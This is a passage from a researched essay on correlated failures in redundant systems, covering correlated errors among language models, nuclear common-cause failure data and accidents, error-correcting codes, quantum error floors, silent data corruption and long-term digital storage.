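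Programs can also share a mistake without failing on the same tests. In one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of looking at the overall size of a grid instead of how its contents were arranged. A tester who saw only the different patterns might have overestimated the programs' diversity.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate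 models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

These two results can both be true because Nogueira and colleagues measured how often programs fail on the same test, while Kim and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer once both have failed. Strong models could fail together less often but be harder to catch when they do, because their identical answers would win a vote without disagreement. Part of the effect may also come from errors in the answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake if the key is wrong. Neither group tested the strongest models of 2026.

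Models with different names aren't necessarily different, either. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Averaging forecasts from three equally accurate forecasters reduces the error variance by two-thirds when their errors are uncorrelated, but by only 15% at a correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

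### Different models with the same evidence

Even models with no weaknesses in common can fail together if they rely on the same faulty information. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, studied AI agents that vote on risky actions, such as deleting a copy of a database. If a monitoring tool wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, every agent that relies on the tool may approve the deletion. He and Yu call the agents that one such fault can reach an "epistemic fault domain". Three different computers all reading the single faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX would have had the same weakness.

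One measure of protection is the smallest number of separate faults that could together reach enough agents to approve an action. Suppose three of five agents must approve, and three of them read the same monitoring data, so one fault in that data is enough. Adding agents while still requiring three approvals can't raise this number, because the original three can still approve the action on their own. The system needs separate sources of evidence, or a stricter voting rule that agents sharing one source can't satisfy.

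He and Yu simulated a vote in which an action needed approval from two of three agents. When three different models read the same corrupted evidence, they approved 96.8% of the unsafe actions. Three copies of one model approved 6.7% when they had separate sources and only one source was corrupted. Using different models as well as separate sources did not change that figure. But He and Yu chose the failure probabilities behind these percentages, and this comparison left out faults that a family of models might share. The simulation shows how a common source can make a vote fail, but not whether separate evidence matters more than different models in practice. He and Yu also wrote 120 tasks for testing real models but did not report any results from them.

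Experiments on the 1986 programs give some evidence that varying the input can help. Littlewood and colleagues describe a test in which researchers slightly altered inputs that had made a program fail, then ran the program on the altered versions. The chance that the program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

### Very rare failures

Experiments of this size can disprove independence, but Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming it at the failure rates the strictest targets require. It is also unsafe to extrapolate from the joint failures that do appear. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones, which would leave well-tested programs with a higher proportion of shared faults. The UCLA landing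 programs fit this idea. Two of the 82 faults found before acceptance formed an identical pair, compared with two of the 11 found afterwards. But these numbers are small, and Nogueira and colleagues' finding about stronger models suggests that better programs might fail in more varied ways.

Better AI models will also make this kind of experiment less informative. All eleven programs that Ron and colleagues accepted from OpenAI's Codex agent handled the million inputs without a failure. An experiment with only those programs would have found no joint failures and could not have shown whether they shared rarer faults.

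## Operating and accident records of common-cause failures

Nuclear plants have some of the best records of redundant machines failing together, because they regularly test their backup equipment and report what they find. Shared failures are too rare in any one country to study well, so in 1994 several countries began pooling their records in the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), now part of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Its members operate almost half of the world's reactors.

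The exchange counts failures by group, meaning a set of similar components that do the same job in one plant, such as the emergency diesel generators that supply power when the grid fails. In a complete failure, one cause disables every component in the group at about the same time. In a partial failure, it disables at least two components but not all of them. The table's figures come from *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026). Most of the events in the table were milder than either kind of failure and often only weakened the components.

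| Component | Group-years observed | All shared events | Partial failures | Complete failures | Group-years per complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency diesels | 7,259 | 394 | 21 | 36 | 202 |
| Safety and relief valves | 17,437 | 306 | 44 | 22 | 793 |
| Centrifugal pumps | 40,242 | 460 | 44 | 48 | 838 |
| Check valves | 25,048 | 124 | 26 | 15 | 1,670 |
| Motor-operated valves | 32,497 | 200 | 37 | 10 | 3,250 |
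| All types | 209,430 | 2,197 | 267 | 173 | 1,211 |

A plant's emergency diesels therefore all failed together about once every 200 years. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Lessons Learnt from Common-Cause Failure of Emergency Diesel Generators* (2018) covers 224 diesel events up to 2012, and only eight came to light when a plant needed its diesels. Tests or maintenance revealed most of the others whose discovery is on record. If a latent fault appears at a random time and lasts until the next monthly test, all the diesels are out of action about 1/4,800 of the time. With yearly tests, the fraction would be 1/400.

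Mistakes in design, manufacture or construction caused 98 of the diesel events (44%), but only 5 of these disabled the whole group. Staff errors and faulty procedures caused 57 events, 11 of which disabled the whole group. Harsh conditions such as fire, moisture or extreme temperatures caused 19 events, 4 of which disabled the whole group. Human error threatens redundancy because the same staff usually follow the same procedure on every component in a group. Chatri and colleagues suggest giving the work to different people, a form of diversity that needs no new equipment.

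### Estimating the beta factor

The Idaho National Laboratory keeps a similar database for the NRC and uses it to estimate what fraction of failures are shared. For 2006 to 2020, Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, counted about 153 separate failures of emergency diesels to start and just one shared failure. They combined these with a prior based on failures of all kinds of components from 1997 to 2015. For a pair of components, the prior has the same weight as 22.9 failure events, of which 0.47 were shared. Adding the diesel data gives

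(0.47 + 1) / (22.9 + 154.4) = 0.83%

The estimated share of failure events that disable both diesels in a pair has a 90% range of 0.09% to 2.2%. Ma and Kvarfordt also list this share as the beta factor. The share of individual diesel failures that occur in these events is nearly twice as high, because each event counts as two failures.

The estimate is 1.4% for diesels that start but then stop running, 1.1% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, and 3 to 5% for some valves. The highest, 15%, is for the moving screens that keep debris out of cooling water, when extreme conditions outside the plant block them. The 1% beta factor in the earlier example of three safeguards is therefore realistic for much of this equipment.

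Estimates for larger groups require more guesswork. The one shared failure to start struck a pair of diesels, so nobody knows whether a third or fourth would also have failed. The analysts assume that each extra diesel would have had a 50% chance of failing, so the event counts as a quarter of a complete failure in a group of four. Before 2003 they assumed 85%, which would make the event count as 72% of a complete failure. For the share of failures that disable all four diesels, the 90% range runs from 0.0004% to 0.47%, more than a thousandfold. When a cause has only weakened the components, analysts also have to judge how likely it was to disable one, two or all of them.

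Common-cause failure estimates also depend on the choice of prior. When analysts replaced the general prior with separate ones for pumps, valves, generators and other components, using the same failure data, the estimates for pumps and generators fell by 10 to 70%, while some of those for valves doubled (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*).

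American plants had about 33 shared failures a year in 1997–2001 but only about three a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety but leaves analysts with less data. For example, only five American reactors have two or more turbine-driven pumps for backup feedwater. None of those pumps failed to start from 2006 to 2020, so the estimate for a pair of them is the prior, about 2%. Pooling data from more countries helps, although Chatri and colleagues warn that designs, maintenance and reporting rules differ between countries.

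### Browns Ferry, 1975

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were using a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall when the flame set fire to foam insulation. According to an NRC bulletin, they tried to put the fire out where it had started, apparently without realising that a draught was spreading it on the far side of the wall. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear reports in *40th anniversary of Browns Ferry fire* that the fire damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety.

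The fire disabled all of the emergency core cooling systems for Unit 1 and most of those for Unit 2 (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). The systems were redundant, but their cables ran close enough together for one fire to reach them all. Multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities would not have accounted for this shared vulnerability.

Diversity did help, though nobody had planned it. Operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure in Unit 1, then supplied water with a condensate booster pump, which normally serves electricity production. The water above the core fell from 201 inches to 43, which left about an hour before the fuel would have been uncovered, according to What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire*. But an event diagram published by the NRC shows that the relief valves later failed closed, which cut off the booster pump's water until workers repaired them.

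### Forsmark, 2006

On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard outside the Swedish reactor Forsmark 1 sent a voltage disturbance into the plant. The reactor had four backup power trains, each able to supply half the power needed in an emergency. Each train had a diesel generator and a battery-backed supply meant to keep vital equipment running without a break.

Two of the four battery-backed supplies shut down. According to the European Nuclear Society, the converter that draws power from the battery in each one switched off before the protection on the charging side could act. The diesel generators in the same trains relied on those supplies to measure their speed, so they could not take over automatically. Operators also lost some of their control-room displays. They restored power by hand after about 22 minutes, and the core stayed adequately cooled throughout.

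The four trains were separate, but all were connected to the same grid and used the same kind of battery-backed supply. The diesels also depended on the batteries they were supposed to support. Exactly two trains survived, the minimum the design required. *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006), a review by Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology (KTH), found that the manufacturer had not fully explained why the other two failed, so it is hard to say how close the plant came to losing all four.

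Forsmark also had a different source of power, a 70-kilovolt line. It should have connected automatically, but an incorrectly wired protective device on the main generator prevented this. The diversity helped only after the operators connected the line themselves. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of Country Regulatory Response to the Forsmark-1 Event 25 July 2006* (2011) warns that other nuclear plants could have similar electrical weaknesses.

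### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off Fukushima Daiichi's grid power, and the emergency diesels started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, which its owner had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. Afterwards, only one of the plant's thirteen emergency diesel generators could still supply power.

Three reactor cores melted after the plant lost grid power and its diesel generators. The safety case had treated these losses as largely separate problems, but the earthquake caused both. The generators for different reactors were on the same coastline and exposed to the same flood, which also disabled some of the backup batteries. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* points out that the batteries were supposed to last up to eight hours while workers restored power, which took nine days.

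Ten of the generators needed seawater for cooling, and the tsunami wrecked the shoreline pumps that supplied it. Many of these generators were also in basements that flooded. The other three were air-cooled and stayed dry, but two of them were useless because water had flooded the electrical panels that carried their power. The third belonged to Unit 6, which stood on ground about 3 metres higher than Units 1 to 4, and its panels stayed dry. Workers used it to power cooling for both Unit 6 and neighbouring Unit 5, and neither suffered core damage.

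Air cooling was therefore necessary but not enough. The surviving generator also had to be in a different location, as did everything between it and the equipment it powered. Ten more seawater-cooled generators in the basements would have made no difference.

### Sagan's problem of redundancy

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, that more guards could make the sites less secure.

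Adding guards can increase the risk of theft, partly because any guard could be a thief or accomplice. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her. Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of attacking a site each year, and each guard independently misses 10% of attacks. Each guard has a 0.1% chance per year of helping thieves, and one helper is enough for them to succeed. The yearly risk of theft is about 0.6% with one guard and 0.25% with two, but it rises to 0.31% with three and about 1% with ten.

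Guards may also shirk if they expect someone else to catch a problem. If a lone guard misses 10% of intruders, and two guards relax until each misses 35%, the pair will miss about 12%. Finally, extra protection can make managers overconfident. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA had accepted damage to a rubber seal in its booster rockets partly because there was a second seal behind it, but the cold on the morning of the launch stiffened both seals.

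The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee fits Sagan's account. Three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and reached the building where the United States stores weapons-grade uranium. Guards had become used to false alarms and responded slowly.

But extra layers have also prevented disasters. In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. In one, several safety devices operated as though the crew had released it deliberately, and a single remaining switch prevented a nuclear explosion. In 440 events in the ICDE data, one cause completely disabled at least two components, but in 267 of those (61%) at least one other component in the group did not fail completely. A group of two has no third component to survive, so the benefit of adding one is probably larger than this suggests.

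Whether an extra layer helps depends heavily on what it can do by itself. The switches in the Goldsboro bomb could only block a detonation, so adding another could hardly cause one. A guard with a key, however, can let a thief in. If the door opens only when two guards act together, the insider risk in the example above largely disappears unless they conspire. Warning systems are more like the single guard, because a false alarm from any of them may provoke a response. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) cites Sagan's earlier finding that false signals from safety devices and backups in America's missile-warning system nearly started nuclear wars.

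Sagan is right that adding people can increase the danger, and that a calculation that assumes they are independent will not include this effect. His argument applies less strongly to passive equipment, although people still have to maintain it. Requiring several parties to agree also lets any one of them stop a safeguard from acting when it is needed.

### Causes missing from the records

In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four engines stopped. They restarted after the aircraft descended out of the cloud. Downer writes that the industry had thought such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. Years of reliable service had not revealed this risk because no airliner had yet flown through enough ash.

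In 2008, an electrical fault at CERN's Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the flow was far greater than the "maximum credible incident" in an earlier risk analysis.

Records for newer technology may lack even fairly common causes of failure. The ICDE has only ten common-cause failures of digital control systems, from 59 group-years of observation, and five of them disabled every redundant part. A rate estimated from so few events would be unreliable.

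Data from more plants adds little information about causes that would strike all of them at once, such as an extreme solar storm that brought down power grids around the world. The evidence on these causes depends mainly on how many years the records cover, and the ICDE's cover about fifty. A cause that occurs once in a thousand years on average has only a 5% chance of appearing in that time, but is almost certain to occur within 10,000 years. By the 3/t rule, fifty years without such an event show with 95% confidence only that it happens less often than about once every 17 years.

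## Error correction in theory and in measured systems

Emergency pumps and generators usually come in groups of two to four, and staff may test them only once a month. A computer can keep far more copies of a piece of data and compare them many times a day. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that digital error correction could preserve an institution's values without error for millions or even billions of years. The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that errors are mostly independent, and careful measurements keep finding correlated errors.

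### Codes for storing data

The simplest error-correcting code stores each bit several times and takes a majority vote. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a vote among three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and a vote among five about 0.001%. Each extra pair of copies cuts the error rate roughly thirtyfold, but also increases the storage space needed for every bit.

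In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that much less is enough. His method encodes long blocks of bits together, so that each extra bit helps to check many others. If every bit flips independently with probability p, the chance of any error in a message can be as small as the sender likes, provided that encoding lengthens the message by a factor of more than 1/C, where

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

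At p = 1% the factor is 1.09, and at p = 10% it is 1.88. A stricter error target requires longer blocks, but the factor stays the same. Shannon's proof did not show how to build such codes, but the best modern ones come close to his limit.

Real errors often arrive in bursts, as when a scratch crosses a disc. Engineers therefore scatter neighbouring bits across many blocks, so that a burst does a little damage to each block instead of ruining one. This works only if the burst is smaller than the area they scatter the bits over.

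### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

An error-correcting code is no use if the circuits that check and repair the data fail. In 1952 John von Neumann considered whether a machine could compute reliably when every part sometimes fails, including the parts that correct errors.

His scheme replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same bit, and each logic gate with a matching set of gates. After each step, a further set of gates restores the bundle. Each of these takes three wires at random and passes on the majority value. Suppose a fraction x of the wires are wrong, and each majority gate gives the wrong output with probability ε (epsilon). The fraction wrong after the vote is about

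x′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

The expression 3x² − 2x³ is the chance that at least two of the three wires are wrong. If ε is 1%, a bundle with 10% of its wires wrong improves to 3.7%, then to 1.4%, and settles just above 1%, so most of its wires keep the right value. If ε is more than one in six, the gates add errors faster than the votes remove them, and the bundle drifts until half its wires are wrong and it carries no information. One in six is the error threshold for storing a bit this way, meaning the component error rate below which adding redundancy makes the whole more reliable. A machine that also has to compute needs gates with a lower error rate.

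Below the threshold, the chance that most of a bundle is wrong falls exponentially with the number of wires, so a longer computation needs only slightly larger bundles. For w operations, bundle size grows as log w and total work as w log w, a result that Forethought credits to von Neumann and Nicholas Pippenger. Going from a million operations to a trillion, with the same overall chance of error, roughly doubles the bundle size. All this assumes that the gates fail independently. The wires are chosen at random to keep those that went wrong together out of the same vote.

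Von Neumann's machine needs somebody to lay out its wiring, but the mathematician Peter Gács showed that correction can work without a central plan. He used cellular automata, which are arrays of identical cells that repeatedly update according to the states of their neighbours. On a flat grid, a rule due to Andrei Toom is enough to preserve a bit. Each cell takes the majority value of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour, so any island of errors gradually shrinks and disappears. In 1986 Gács published a design for a single line of cells, where no such simple rule is known and many researchers had thought reliable memory impossible. Groups of cells act together as one larger, more reliable cell, groups of those act as a still larger one, and so on, with each level repairing damage too big for the level below. An infinite line of such cells can store information and compute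 forever if the error rate is low enough. A finite line eventually fails, because there is always some chance that all its cells go wrong at once.

Proofs of this kind can allow a little dependence between errors, provided the probability of errors at any k chosen places and times is at most εᵏ. If ε is one in a million, an event that damages a thousand particular cells together must have a probability of at most 10⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰, and real fires, power surges and faulty instructions are all more likely than that.

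### A petabyte for a billion years

Finnveden estimated how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, intact for a billion years. He starts from a reported error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. At that rate, an unprotected bit would flip five or six times on average in a billion years and has a 0.4% chance of never flipping.

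He then supposes that the computer stores five copies of each bit and resets them once a day to the majority value. Losing the bit takes three flips among the five copies on the same day. There are ten ways to choose three copies from five, so the daily probability is

10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³²

Multiplying the daily loss rate per bit by 3.65 × 10¹¹ days and 8 × 10¹⁵ bits gives about 0.0001 expected losses, so the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving. With three copies, about two million bits would be lost.

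The scheme uses far more space than Shannon's theory requires. A standard code that adds 30 check bits to every 993 bits of data can repair any three flips in a block. With the same daily repairs, it would bring the chance of any loss below one in 100 million using 3% more space instead of 400%. If bits flip independently, storage is therefore a solved problem for a civilisation that keeps supplying electricity and replacing worn-out hardware, as Finnveden assumes it will.

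Now suppose one in a million of a copy's bit flips has a cause that also flips that bit in every other copy, so the majority vote returns the wrong value. This is a beta factor of 10⁻⁶, about ten thousand times lower than the estimates for nuclear plant equipment.

| Copies of each bit | Expected losses, independent flips | Expected losses, one flip in a million shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 million bits | 4 × 10¹⁰ bits |
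| 5 | 0.0001 bits | 4 × 10¹⁰ bits |
| 7 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ bits | 4 × 10¹⁰ bits |

About one bit in 180,000 would be lost, however many copies there were. For the data to have a 96% chance of surviving intact, no more than one flip in 10¹⁸ could be shared. Nobody could confirm this rate from experience, because the bits in the five copies would flip only about 2 × 10¹⁷ times in the billion years.

Finnveden does allow for larger accidents by adding four sites, each with its own set of five copies. If each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and staff restore it within a day, the chance of losing all five sites on the same day is 10⁻¹⁵. The probability that at least one site survives at all times is then 99.96%. The extra sites would also protect against many shared flips, such as those from a faulty memory controller, as long as somebody noticed the damage and knew which site to trust.

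But the sites also have to fail independently. If one site loss in a million came from something that struck all five, such as a bad software update or a war, the data would last about 2.7 million years on average. Forethought accepts that independence is a fair assumption only for small hardware errors, and treats worldwide catastrophes and deliberate attacks separately. So the petabyte estimate is good evidence that random bit flips won't end a long-lived institution. It is weak evidence of how long the data would last, and it doesn't cover changes in an AI system's goals that arise from correct computation.

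### Error floors in quantum computers

Ordinary memory fails too rarely for researchers to observe the limits of an error-correcting code in the laboratory. Quantum computers make these limits easier to study because their basic units, called qubits, go wrong about once in a thousand operations even in good machines, and researchers record the errors in detail. Forethought sees no reason why advanced AI would need quantum hardware, but the experiments test the same principle of redundancy.

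Theorists proved a quantum version of the threshold result in 1996. *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) put the threshold at about 0.75% for the surface code, which spreads one protected qubit over a square grid of physical ones. Below the threshold p_thr, the error rate per cycle of checking is roughly proportional to

(p / p_thr)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p is the error rate of the physical qubits and d, the code distance, measures the size of the code. The exponent is the number of separate errors needed to make the code fail. *Characterizing Quantum Error Correction Performance of Radiation-induced Errors* (2026) points out that general studies of the surface code assume a uniform or average error rate for individual qubits, whereas radiation produces errors that cluster in space and time. A single burst can therefore cause enough errors to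 make the code fail.

Google has run experiments with repetition codes, which correct only one of the two kinds of qubit error but can reach much lower error rates than the surface code. On an early processor, described in *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit*, the error rate reached 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per cycle at distance 25. A single high-energy impact, which affected 0.15% of the trials, accounted for about nine-tenths of that rate. Engineers then changed the metal layers in each qubit to block the stray particles that radiation releases, a technique called gap engineering. According to *Beyond NISQ* (2025), this reduced error bursts from about one every ten seconds to about one an hour.

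Google Quantum AI (2024) tested the improved design in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*. Its surface code operated below the threshold, with errors falling by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance rose by two. For repetition codes the factor was 8.4, but only up to a distance of about 15. Beyond that, the error rate levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. Had the trend continued to distance 29, the largest code tested, the rate would have fallen by a further factor of about three million. In 20 billion cycles, or five and a half hours, the team saw six large bursts of errors, each affecting around 30 neighbouring qubits, and could not identify the cause.

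Researchers have since explained much of this floor. In *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that radiation still shifts the frequencies of many qubits at once for about a thousandth of a second, or roughly a thousand correction cycles. Bursts affecting more than half the qubits came about every 22 minutes, a rate comparable to that of the bursts seen in 2024. The team added control pulses that cancel slow frequency shifts, which shortened the disruption to about ten millionths of a second. They warn that this may not work directly for other codes and the hardware still needs more protection.

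The radiation seems to be largely cosmic. Pinckney, McJunkin and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Radiation-Induced Errors in Superconducting Qubits Protected with Various Gap-Engineering Strategies*, exposed gap-engineered qubits to particles from a small americium source and produced correlated errors that subsided about as quickly as Google's. The particles deposit about as much energy as protons and neutrons from cosmic rays, which arrive at about the right rate to explain the hourly bursts. Running a processor 15 to 30 metres underground would shield it from many of these protons and neutrons.

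Google has also found a correlated error that is not caused by radiation. In *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction*, Eickbusch, Noll and colleagues (2026) looked for faults that persist from one cycle to the next. At first, each extra cycle of checking cut the chance of error by at least half, but after about ten cycles each one cut it by less than 10%. Some qubits were heating into an energy state that the usual reset did not clear, and they corrupted their neighbours' checks for 10 to 15 cycles. The team's model predicts that, if uncorrected, this fault would become the main source of error at distances of about 11 to 13. Switching to a circuit that resets every qubit every two cycles raised the error rate about tenfold in short runs but cut it about a hundredfold at 60 cycles, to at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. One of 320 million 60-cycle runs failed, because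 of another burst of radiation.

Different hardware may avoid some of these faults. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Potter, 2026) reports an error rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ on a Quantinuum processor that uses trapped ions as qubits. The rate fell twelvefold with each step up in distance. It is still about 50,000 times higher than Google's 2024 floor, so a similar floor could exist but not have appeared yet.

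This record supports both optimists and pessimists about redundancy. The error floor fell by a factor of more than ten thousand between Google's two repetition-code experiments, so correlated errors can be reduced. But engineers achieved this by finding a cause and changing the hardware, and larger codes alone could not have lowered the floor. Like the aviation industry, the engineers had repeated failures to learn from.

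### Silent data corruption

Ordinary processors can give wrong answers too. Error-correcting codes protect data in storage or in transit between machines, but they don't help if a faulty chip calculates the wrong number and then stores it correctly, because every copy of the number will agree. Engineers call undetected errors "silent data corruption." *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) explains that it is rare in everyday computing but a growing concern in systems with huge numbers of chips.

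*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) collects figures on silent data corruption. Meta found that it affected about one in 1,000 of its machines, and large AI training runs can expect an incident every one to two weeks. In a 2007 study, CERN wrote about 97 petabytes across 3,000 computers over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, or about 1.2 parts in a billion. Finnveden's flip rate would give 2.7 parts in a billion over the same period, so his assumption about the amount of damage looks reasonable.

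His assumption about its pattern is harder to defend. CERN's study found 500 errors on just 100 of the computers. If those errors account for all the lost data, each destroyed about a quarter of a megabyte on average. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million hours of simulated faults in a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. This matters because the codes in common computer memory typically correct one wrong bit per word and can miss some larger errors.

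Operators can reduce silent corruption once they know about it. When Meta added AMD processors to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's, its engineers faced three new kinds of failure, including silent corruption. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that the rate of failed training runs has since more than halved from its peak. Automatic detection still misses many faults. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector on two small language models by corrupting their calculations during training. The detector caught 71% of the faults in one model and 63% in the other, with false alarms on only 0.06% of steps. It caught fewer than half of the faults that altered just ten numbers.

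A more reliable method is to repeat the calculation on a second machine. If one machine in 1,000 is defective and the defects are unrelated, both machines are defective in only one pair in a million, and the error goes unnoticed only if both make the same mistake. Repetition doesn't catch a design flaw that the machines share. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong, and every Pentium with the flaw would have given the same wrong answer.

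### A million steps without an error

Language models make mistakes far more often than processors, so they are a harder test of error correction. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Models of the time, working alone, made an error within a few hundred moves.

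Their system, MAKER, made a fresh request to a small OpenAI model for every move. The request contained only the current position, the previous move and a strategy that always works. MAKER kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

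To complete s steps without error with probability t, the system needs a lead of at least

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

rounded up to a whole number. For a 95% chance of solving the puzzle, a model that is right 99.9% of the time needs a lead of three votes, and one that is right 90% of the time needs eight. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER completed every move correctly.

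The required lead grows as the logarithm of the number of steps, much as the size of von Neumann's bundles does. At the same accuracy, a system that made one decision per second for a billion years would need a lead of six votes. But the formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that errors are independent.

An early check seemed to support this. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two steps of the full puzzle. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Such answers tended to come from runs in which the model's reasoning had gone wrong, so MAKER discarded them and queried the model again. This removed some but not all of the correlated errors, and one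 step took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

A few difficult steps can ruin a long task. If the model has only a 40% chance of getting a move right, and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting until one move leads by three votes picks the right move 23% of the time. Requiring a ten-vote lead lowers this to 2%. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in majority voting. The system would need to ask the question differently. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the request or using a mixture of models, although models from different companies also share mistakes.

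The puzzle was an easy case because its steps were nearly uniform and the model had a correct strategy to follow. Even for steps like these, the 3/t rule shows only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than about three decisions in a million go wrong. At one decision per second, that limit would allow 90 billion wrong decisions in a billion years.

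## Preserving digital information for centuries and millennia

Digital information will be useful in a thousand years only if the bits survive, people still have the means to interpret them, and someone keeps paying for and maintaining the storage. Finnveden's petabyte calculation covers the survival of the bits and assumes the continued funding and maintenance. Baker, Shah and colleagues consider all three conditions in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (2006) and rank lack of money as the biggest threat.

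### Finding damage in time

Their model describes data kept as two copies. Some faults, such as a disk crash, are obvious at once, and repair can start immediately. Latent faults, such as an unreadable block of data, can go unnoticed in an archive for decades. The data are lost if the second copy fails before anyone has found and repaired the damage to the first. When most faults are latent, the average time to loss is about

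αM² / (D + R)

M is the average time before a copy develops a latent fault, D is the average time to find the fault, and R is the time to repair it. The correlation factor α is 1 if the copies fail independently, and smaller if a fault in one copy makes a fault in the other more likely. Repairing a disk takes minutes, so D matters far more than R. Halving D roughly doubles the expected life of the data.

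In the example, each disk develops a latent fault once every 32 years on average. Three times a year, software audits the disks by reading both copies and comparing them, so it finds a fault an average of two months after it occurs.

| Two copies on disk | Average time to loss | Chance of loss in 50 years | Chance of loss in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 32 years | 79% | over 99.99% |
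| Three audits a year, independent faults | 6,129 years | 0.8% | 15% |
| Three audits a year, α = 0.1 | 613 years | 7.8% | 80% |

The figures with audits are too high because the formula counts first faults in only one of the two copies and omits disk crashes that happen while a latent fault is present. With both included, the pair would last about 2,550 years on average if faults were independent. That is still sixty times longer than it would last without audits by the same calculation.

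Baker and colleagues also estimate how much extra copies help when faults are detected immediately. If the copies are independent, each additional one multiplies the average time to data loss by about four million. At the strongest correlation they consider, each additional copy multiplies it by ten. Even that estimate is more optimistic than the beta-factor model, in which extra copies soon stop helping.

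The independence of backups is easy to misjudge. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, its backup across the river took over as planned. But chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching the backup site, and it eventually stopped too. The British Library tries to make its copies more independent by ensuring that no administrator can alter more than one of them. Baker and colleagues think this is safer than requiring two administrators to approve each dangerous action, because both may make the same mistake in a crisis.

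### A guarantee for a century

David Rosenthal asked in *Keeping Bits Safe* (2010) how anyone could be confident of keeping a petabyte for a century. He set a modest target, a 50% chance that every bit survives, and assumed that random flips were the only danger. He calculated that each of the 8 × 10¹⁵ bits would need a half-life (the time after which it has an even chance of having flipped) of 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe.

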